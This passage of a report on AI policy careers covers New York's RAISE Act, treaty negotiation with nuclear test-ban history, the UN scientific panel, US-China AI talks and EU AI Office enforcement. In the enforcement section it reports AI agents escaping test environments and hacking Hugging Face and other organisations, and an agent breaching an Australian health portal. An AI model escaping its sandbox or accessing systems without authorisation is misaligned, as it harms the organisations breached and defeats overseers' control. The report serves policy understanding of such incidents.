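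The revenue test could also let some developers escape the fullest duties. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that many AI developers raise huge investments while earning little, and that Chinese companies generally have lower revenues. Some basic reporting rules still apply to anyone who trains a frontier model. The rules on internal use are stronger. According to the amendment text from the New York State Senate, large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months.

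Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul gave a different reason in her signing memo, objecting to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). There was also a reasonable case for matching California, which Bores had made himself. He told Labenz that a single standard was "way better" for companies, and he had won the industry's support for an earlier bill on employment contracts by copying a California law exactly.

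A provision dropped from one state's bill can reappear in another state's law. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Bores said that legislators with similar plans in about six states shared a group text, so his draft may have influenced the Illinois law, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The final law also created jobs in a new office of New York's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, which will carry it out. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026 and planned to add more staff within months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the budget for the law at $10.4 million and describes Gilman as a former general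 counsel and compliance head. A lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office that has to write procedures. The office will also need people who can tell whether a developer's risk summary rests on an adequate test, though a new research centre at Binghamton University will help review companies' safety frameworks.

### The campaign against Bores

By November 2025 Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. That month the super PAC Leading the Future announced that he would be its first target. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's funders include the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

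Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million supporting him, over $13 million of it from a group in a network that Anthropic funds indirectly. On 23 June 2026 he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% with most votes counted. Lasher was once Hochul's director of policy, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

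There is little evidence that the industry bought the result. Lasher had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, along with at least $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. Transformer suggests that the attacks raised his profile. The attacks may still have achieved their purpose if legislators elsewhere decided that an AI bill wasn't worth the trouble, but we can't tell that from one primary.

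### Experiments on informing officials

Bores could write his own clauses, but most technical staff have to persuade someone else. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) tested whether research findings persuade politicians, using experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they saw them. They valued studies with larger samples more but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

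In another experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That is a large effect for such a cheap intervention, but the information made no difference to what most municipalities did.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran a field experiment in a US state legislature. Briefing randomly chosen legislators on a bill made them more likely than their colleagues to co-sponsor it. These briefings are closer to what policy staff do, but co-sponsoring a bill is much easier than voting for it against organised opposition.

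Both results probably overstate what a briefing could achieve on AI law. Reminder letters are cheap, researchers had already tested them, no industry lobbies against them, and a mayor can adopt them without anyone else's vote. Nobody has comparable trial evidence that an incident-reporting rule prevents harm, and legislators who hear from a technical adviser may also hear from a developer's lobbyist. Even after the RAISE Act passed both chambers, its sponsors had to bargain with a governor who preferred another text. Neither experiment measured the effect of employing a specialist for a year or more. That effect could be larger, because a permanent adviser can earn trust and return to a subject when an amendment arrives.

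### Whose priorities, and whose mistakes

The best argument for these jobs is that small choices of wording can have large effects, as with the definition of deployment in the RAISE Act, and few people there can foresee them. But staff don't choose their subjects. Someone who thinks log retention is the most urgent problem in AI may spend the year on chatbots and children because that is what their member cares about. They may also have to draft the best case for a position they think is wrong.

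Congressional posts are nearly always partisan, according to 80,000 Hours, and for many roles even a past donation can tie a person to one party. The majority party's staff have more influence, so an election can cause a staffer to lose influence or their job. 80,000 Hours also warns that people can do harm by associating AI safety with one political camp. Spending $19 million in a Democratic primary seems to carry some of that risk.

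A well-meant provision can also fail or backfire. 80,000 Hours cites the federal opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. Deaths kept rising through 2022. A rule based on training compute could fail in the same way if dangerous abilities come to depend on something else.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, had a different complaint about the distillation clause. It argued that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't assess every smaller model that others might distil from it. This overstates the June bill, which required the developer to describe how it tested whether its model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of catastrophic harm. The complaint is stronger against modification, which the bill also required developers to consider.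 Anyone can modify a model once its weights are public, so a cautious developer might decide not to publish them. People disagree about whether that would help or harm safety, but staff who draft such a clause should at least know that it could happen.

Some legislatures can correct mistakes more easily than others. Bores told Tech Brew that New York passed 774 laws in 2023 while Congress passed 27, and that the state regularly lets laws expire, renews them or changes them. A drafter who doubts that a definition will last can write in an expiry date or a regular review. Under a similar provision in the RAISE Act, DIGIT must report every year from January 2028 on the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the law it recommends.

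## Diplomats and technical advisers in treaty negotiation

Changing a treaty normally takes the agreement of the states that joined it, so mistakes last longer than a bad definition in a New York law, which legislators can correct in their next session. This is one reason to have someone in the delegation who understands the technology. The best-documented example of technical advice in treaty talks is the attempt from 1958 to 1963 to ban nuclear tests. Scientists' measurements largely determined which kinds of test the final treaty covered. The measurements could not settle how many inspections a suspicious government should accept on its own soil, and the talks on a complete ban failed because governments could not agree on that number.

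As of late November 2026, no AI treaty provides for intrusive verification, in which other parties may put inspectors or instruments on a state's territory to check that it complies. Existing AI agreements have created few posts, and most of the work on them is legal or diplomatic.

### From mandate to review

Suppose several governments want to exchange the reports they collect under the invented 15-day incident rule. Before talks begin, each government gives its negotiators a mandate that sets out what they may accept and what they must refuse. Ministries argue over what the mandate should say. A security ministry might refuse to share any report that shows how a model broke into a computer, even though other countries may want those reports most.

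Each government then names a delegation. If the states disagree about facts, they may set up an expert working group to answer narrow questions, such as which logs an investigator needs. The diplomats who write the group's terms of reference have a lot of influence because they can leave out an awkward question.

Negotiators then work through a draft, usually putting square brackets around words they have not agreed on. The UN resolution that created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance is not a treaty, but diplomats negotiated it in much the same way, and its drafts show how such a text changes. The second draft, which the United Nations (2025) published in June, listed "capacity gaps" as a topic for the dialogue. The third draft (United Nations, 2025) added open-source software, open data and open AI models, and proposed that meetings alternate between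 Geneva and New York. A fourth draft in July dropped a request for the Assembly's president to appoint diplomats to steer talks on a further AI resolution, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In the final version, the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the list of topics mentions high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries.

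Diplomats can write "open AI models" into a list without a computer science degree, but a specialist could warn them that the phrase may cause trouble later if their government also wants developers to keep the weights of dangerous models secret.

Once negotiators settle the text, authorised representatives sign it. Most major treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them, which in the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it, and the parties then meet regularly to review it. Some treaties can be updated in response to new evidence. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten existing controls by a vote, without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty with a training-compute threshold would need a similar provision, since the threshold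 could become outdated.

### Who does what in a delegation

Another delegation might propose a duty to notify whenever a company's AI agent gains unauthorised access to a computer in a foreign country. The career diplomat would then have to judge whether the other governments could accept a rule that makes them admit that one of their companies lost control of its product, and what they would want in return. The diplomat also reports to the capital and asks for new instructions when the old ones no longer fit.

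The legal adviser checks whether "shall" appears where the mandate allows only "should", whether the state can carry out the duty under its own law, and whether a notification would amount to accepting liability. Defining "unauthorised" is mainly the legal adviser's job too. The technical adviser asks whether the company would know, before the deadline, which country the computer was in, because cloud services spread their customers' data over several countries. If the company often wouldn't know, the delegation should propose a different trigger.

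Technical advisers usually sit behind the diplomat, explain proposals during breaks and talk to their counterparts in other delegations. Those conversations can reveal what the other side needs, but can also mislead it about what the adviser's government has agreed to offer.

Foreign ministries mostly recruit generalists. US Foreign Service officers enter through a written examination and an interview-based assessment, then change posts every few years. Their first posting often involves processing visas. An engineer who wants to work on AI from the start will probably do better in a civil service post in Washington or on a temporary placement. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists with doctorates in the State Department and other agencies. Delegations also borrow people from universities, companies and government testing institutes for a single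 round of talks.

International secretariats prepare drafts, organise meetings and write background papers. When they hire, an applicant's nationality can matter as much as their knowledge of AI. The UN recruits through open competitions and through a Young Professionals Programme for people aged 32 or under from countries that are underrepresented on its staff. Governments also pay for some of their own citizens to work there as junior professional officers. The Council of Europe, which negotiated the main AI treaty so far, generally hires only nationals of its member states.

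### What the Geneva experts concluded

In the spring of 1958, US President Dwight Eisenhower and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed that scientists should study whether anyone could detect a breach of a nuclear test ban, though the two leaders had not agreed to a ban itself. Experts from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. James Fisk, a vice-president of Bell Laboratories, led the Western team. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which also included an experienced diplomat.

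In their report, the experts recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about 10 on ships, with aircraft to collect radioactive debris. They thought this network had a good chance of detecting and identifying explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about 1 to 5 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Underground explosions were harder to identify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Among continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, the experts expected the network to recognise about 90% as earthquakes. That would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be secret tests, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to be sure.

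The main way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push and others a pull. A clear pull at any station therefore rules out an explosion. But the first movement is small, and background vibration can hide it when the event is weak or far away.

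The number of posts was partly a compromise, which the British delegation brokered after the Americans had first argued for 650 and the Soviets for 100 to 110. The evidence was also thin, since the experts relied heavily on one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. Robert Gilpin argued in *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962) that the US government was wrong to treat the conference as purely technical. His criticism seems fair, because the experts' answer became the starting point for political talks that opened in Geneva on 31 October.

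### How new data undermined the agreement

The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, just before those talks began. The tests showed that the first movement was harder to read than the experts had assumed, and that more earthquakes than they had estimated produced signals like those of an explosion of a given size. American negotiators presented these findings in January 1959. By February 1960 the United States was proposing to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons, four times the yield in the Geneva estimate.

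A country could also cheat by testing in a large enough underground cavity. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that this could make the explosion's signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a ban, had to explain this to Soviet scientists in late 1959. He wrote in *The Atlantic* the next year that it had embarrassed him, because it implied that the Americans expected the Soviets to cheat on a massive scale. Latter's calculation also did not cover whether a country could dig so large a hole unnoticed.

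Soviet scientists disputed the new data, and the two sides failed to produce an agreed report on underground tests. Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts. Yet scientists from the same governments had agreed that summer on how satellites could detect tests in space. The physics of underground tests was less certain, and the political stakes were also higher, because every additional earthquake that scientists couldn't distinguish from a test was an argument for another foreign inspection in the Soviet Union.

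### Three inspections or seven

The United States originally wanted up to 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Better seismology allowed it to ask for fewer, and by early 1963 it would have accepted seven. Khrushchev offered two or three in December 1962. He believed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet official this would be enough, but Dean denied saying so. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also discussed possible compromises with Fedorov and may have added to the confusion.

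Scientists could contribute to this dispute by calculating how likely a given number of inspections was to catch a secret test. Suppose the stations recorded 50 suspicious events a year in the Soviet Union, and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, seven inspections would have a 55% chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 28% chance.

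A seismologist could improve that estimate by reducing the number of suspicious events or helping inspectors choose which ones to visit. But no measurement could show whether a 28% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet government, or how much spying the Soviets should tolerate to reassure American senators. The answers depended on how much each side trusted the other and how much it valued a ban.

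The Americans and British had already offered a way round the problem in August 1962, when they proposed two draft treaties. One banned all tests and required inspections, and the other left out underground tests and required none. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty of the second kind in less than two weeks, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the others' tests with its own instruments from outside their borders. Underground testing remained legal, and both superpowers continued it until the early 1990s.

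### Whether experts shape what states want

Peter Haas called groups like the scientists around these talks "epistemic communities". *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) defines one as a network of professionals whose expertise gives them an authoritative claim to know what policy in their field requires. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. According to Haas, officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their country's interest is, so they ask experts, whose diagnosis then shapes the state's goals. If members of one network advise several governments, those governments' positions may converge.

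Emanuel Adler applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). He argued that American scientists and strategists developed the idea of arms control around 1960, persuaded their own government, and helped to spread it to the Soviet Union. In his account, this led to the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. The experts he describes did more than supply useful facts. They helped persuade both superpowers that leaving themselves open to attack would make them safer, which neither had believed at first.

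One objection is that governments choose the experts who suit them. Until late 1957, Eisenhower heard about nuclear testing mainly from officials and physicists who wanted it to continue. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, he created a science advisory committee whose leading members thought a test ban could work. Their influence depended on whether he chose to listen. James Sebenius, writing in the same journal issue as Haas and Adler, treated an epistemic community as one coalition among many and argued that it succeeds only if it can win over or outmanoeuvre the others.

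Governments do choose which advisers take part in negotiations, but they have less control over what those advisers find. The underground tests of October 1958 weakened the case of American scientists who wanted a test ban, and their government still had to deal with the results. Technical advisers seem to have the most effect when officials have not yet taken a position and the evidence is clear enough that an opponent's experts would accept it.

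Governments choose some of the experts in AI diplomacy too. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel of representatives nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Brazil chose a professor from a mathematics and computer science institute, and Canada chose its chief science adviser. These nominees may well be independent-minded, but a government that dislikes a line of research can nominate someone else.

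### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official with long experience of internet diplomacy, chaired the negotiating committee.

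Some of the technical input came from outside the negotiations. The treaty's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, helped develop a companion method for assessing risks to human rights. Sixty-eight representatives of companies, universities and civil society took part as observers, but Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the states had moved the drafting into a closed group at the request of the United States.

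The treaty requires governments to protect principles such as privacy, transparency and equality when public bodies use AI, and to address the risks from private companies. For companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. The negotiators reached that compromise for political reasons, and they could not have decided which option to prefer just by knowing more about AI.

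Technical knowledge does help with the research exemption. The treaty does not cover research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that uses an unreleased model internally might argue that the model is still exempt. A delegation member who knew how developers work could have pointed out this gap, which Bores closed in the RAISE Act.

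The treaty does not set a compute threshold, require tests of frontier models or provide for international inspections. Each country sets up its own oversight and reports to a conference of the parties on what it has done. The negotiators did not need experts who could verify compliance, as seismologists do for nuclear test bans, because the countries had not promised anything that another country could measure.

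### The UN scientific panel

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed to a UN scientific panel on AI, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, Euronews (2026) reported. China, Russia and European countries voted in favour. The panel's findings may therefore have the least influence on the United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading AI developers.

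Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates, so about one in 65 succeeded. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. They are not all technical, and according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office, they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the co-chairs as Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

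The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations said that more than 30 members would attend the Global Dialogue. They can explain their findings to diplomats there but have no power to negotiate. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, question the members' independence. The UN Secretary-General draws up the shortlist and member states make the appointments. The secretariat sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. The panel's report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but doesn't give amounts or conditions.

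Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture, and they are not hostile to the idea of a panel, since Dignum sat on the body that recommended creating it. Their criticism of the evidence is more serious. The panel warns that developers often assess their own systems, but then relies heavily on developers' benchmark results and similar material. It also presents a broad consensus and notes that no member endorses every point, without showing who disagrees about what. A diplomat judging how solid a finding is would learn more from the disagreements. The experts of 1958 agreed on figures that the next round of tests overturned, and a clearer account of their doubts might have made the new data less surprising.

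### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China first discussed an AI dialogue for 2026 at a summit in May. Avcioglu (2026) reported in *US can hold AI talks with China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent also said the talks were possible because the United States was ahead.

After a second summit on 25 September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an American deadline of November for the first meeting. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) sets the two official texts side by side. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI. That difference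 matters little here, but two language versions of a binding agreement would have to match more closely.

Trade officials have led much of this work. According to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, AI came up in New York on 20 September during economic talks that Bessent and the US trade representative held with a Chinese vice-premier. At an earlier round of US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology and a White House official led the American side.

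On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

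Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether technical officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

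Bessent described the most specific result to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These commitments are very different, because the first could cover a system that shoots down an incoming missile in seconds and the second might not. A human could also be "involved" by pressing a button to approve a target they had no time to check. A technical adviser and a lawyer would have to settle such points before anyone could tell whether a country was complying.

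In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree when to notify each other. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports. Triolo suggested unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources as a trigger, which would cover far more than California's definition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

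A two-country channel also leaves out other countries. VOA mentions that Australia accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. The September announcement would not have required Washington or Beijing to tell Australia anything.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and build confidence. But he thought the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new US curbs on AI chips among the threats to those relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

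### What inspections of AI would require

An AI treaty with real limits would be harder to verify than the test ban. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth to instruments in other countries, but training a model produces no comparable signal. Satellites can show a large data centre and perhaps its cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, a state would probably need the operator's records, access to the building or a device attached to the chips. Each could expose commercial or military secrets, the same worry that made the Soviet Union resist inspections.

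Specialists can work on such problems before governments are ready to negotiate. In 1976 an international Group of Scientific Experts began to design and test a worldwide seismic network, 20 years before states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The scientists could not bring about the political change that the treaty required, but they had a workable system ready when it came. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, the top of the range that the Geneva experts proposed for land posts in 1958. It also allows on-site inspections once it is in force, which still requires ratification by more states, including the United States.

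### How many posts there are

These initiatives have produced few full-time jobs. The 40 seats on the UN panel are temporary appointments of established experts. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the UN's regular budget for 2025 included $2.9 million and seven new posts to begin carrying out the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that includes the Global Digital Compact. The Secretary-General had asked for $8.5 million. The seven posts covered the whole pact, so only some of them can be for work on AI.

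Other mandates create even less specialist work. In a budget notice, the United Nations estimated that collecting states' views on military AI would cost $143,800, listed under General Assembly affairs and conference management. That money might pay for documents and meetings, but it would not support a team of AI experts. The US-China channel may need dedicated technical staff, as Triolo suggested, but neither government has announced how many. Those staff could work in existing testing institutes, in which case current employees would take on the work and few new jobs would open.

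The State Department has meanwhile reduced or scattered its own capacity. It created a Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in 2022 and the special envoy's office in early 2023. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation in April 2025, and in July the department dismissed 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers. The new structure dropped the envoy's office and divided the bureau's work. Digital policy moved to the officials responsible for economic affairs, and threats from cyberattacks and AI went to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats under those responsible for arms control.

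It is unclear how many of the dismissed staff worked on AI, and the new bureau may hire specialists. But the split could make an agreement like the incident channel harder to handle, since it concerns both commercial products and national security. The State Department might not be the best place for an American who wants to advise on the talks anyway, since Treasury is leading them.

Denmark appointed the first national tech ambassador in 2017, and many countries have since created similar positions. Most of these diplomats also deal with cybersecurity, data and relations with technology companies, so only part of each job concerns frontier models. The known figures suggest there are dozens, rather than hundreds, of full-time posts worldwide that centre on AI agreements. Instead of waiting for one to open, someone with deep technical knowledge could reasonably work at a university or testing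 institute and advise on treaties when a delegation asks for help.

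## Regulators and export-control officers

Regulators already have binding rules to enforce, while a treaty adviser may wait years for an agreement that anyone can check. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, demand documents from them, evaluate their models and restrict the models' sale in the EU. Its AI Office in Brussels does this work. The closest US federal equivalent is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of advanced chips.

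### An enforcement case, step by step

In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests. These incidents led to the AI Office's first major case.

A case starts with a sign that a company may have broken the rules. Here, the companies provided it by telling the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The office also takes complaints from the public, reports from businesses that build on someone else's model, and confidential tips from people who work with AI developers. A tip that a developer "turned off monitoring" could refer to one harmless experiment or to every agent in the company,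 so the person reading it has to know enough to ask which one it means.

The next step is a request for information. The office sent its first requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, asking them to provide the missing summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

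Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. Mätzler says the document was called "Simple request for information". Companies whose models might cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, also got questions about their additional duties. The Commission has not named the recipients.

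OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

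A lawyer can write much of such a request, since it must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of possible fines, but the questions need an engineer. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. It would therefore be useful to request a list of every program in the test environment that could connect to anything outside it.

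If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or its source code. Technical staff matter most at this step because they have to run tests and compare the company's claims with its training records.

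For example, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Suppose a company reports 8 × 10^24, which is under the limit, and its records show that 8,000 chips ran for 50 days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40% of that, a common rate in large training runs, the total is about 1.4 × 10^25. An official who couldn't do this calculation would have to accept the company's figure, which would be right only if the chips had averaged 23%. Such a low average is possible, because hardware fails and engineers pause runs, but the records should then show the idle time.

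If the evidence points to a breach, the European Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the company see the file and reply in writing. The company might say that an agent escaped only because testers had removed safeguards present in the public version, and an engineer would have to judge whether that explains the failure. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. A promise of "stronger isolation" would be a poor commitment because nobody could check it.

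The companies will probably argue first that the Act doesn't cover the summer's incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before release. Some lawyers agree. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Engineers can't decide what the exemption means, but they may be able to tell from logs whether an agent reached computers in the EU.

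The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts this at more than €9 billion. The size of a fine is mainly a legal and political decision. Ordering a company to withdraw a model also takes technical judgement, because a smaller fix might remove the danger. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The judges are unlikely to be engineers, so officials have to explain the technical evidence in the file in terms the judges can follow.

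By early December 2026, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January, but a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A penalty could be years away. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine of €120 million.

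### Who works at the AI Office

In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other 2026 reports put the safety team at between 36 and about 40.

These figures include lawyers and policy officers, so the number of technical staff is smaller. The Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, but at least two of the office's staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025. It is unclear how many of the office's current staff could run an evaluation of a frontier model.

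The Commission advertised its newest posts as contract positions. Contract staff work for fixed terms, generally up to six years in total for this kind of post, while permanent officials enter through EU-wide competitions. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job advertisements, with very low tax. The pay is good by the standards of most European employers but far below what frontier AI companies offer.

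Staff must be EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, also described an unwritten political wish to balance nationalities. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from advanced technology, said that hiring takes several months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The institute funds Transformer's publisher, but the vacancies suggest he is right about the delays.

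The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

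The office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Most are academics. They serve renewable two-year terms and sign confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the members include Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's panel.

The EU panel has more formal influence than the UN one. Its members can issue an alert about a model by simple majority, and the Commission can use the alert as grounds to demand documents, evaluate the model or require changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about the summer's incidents. Specialists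 who would rather stay at a university may find membership a better route than a contract in Brussels, but part-time experts can't replace staff who follow a case every day.

### Whether the office has enough people

SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Pour Demain, another advocacy group, wants at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety teams. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

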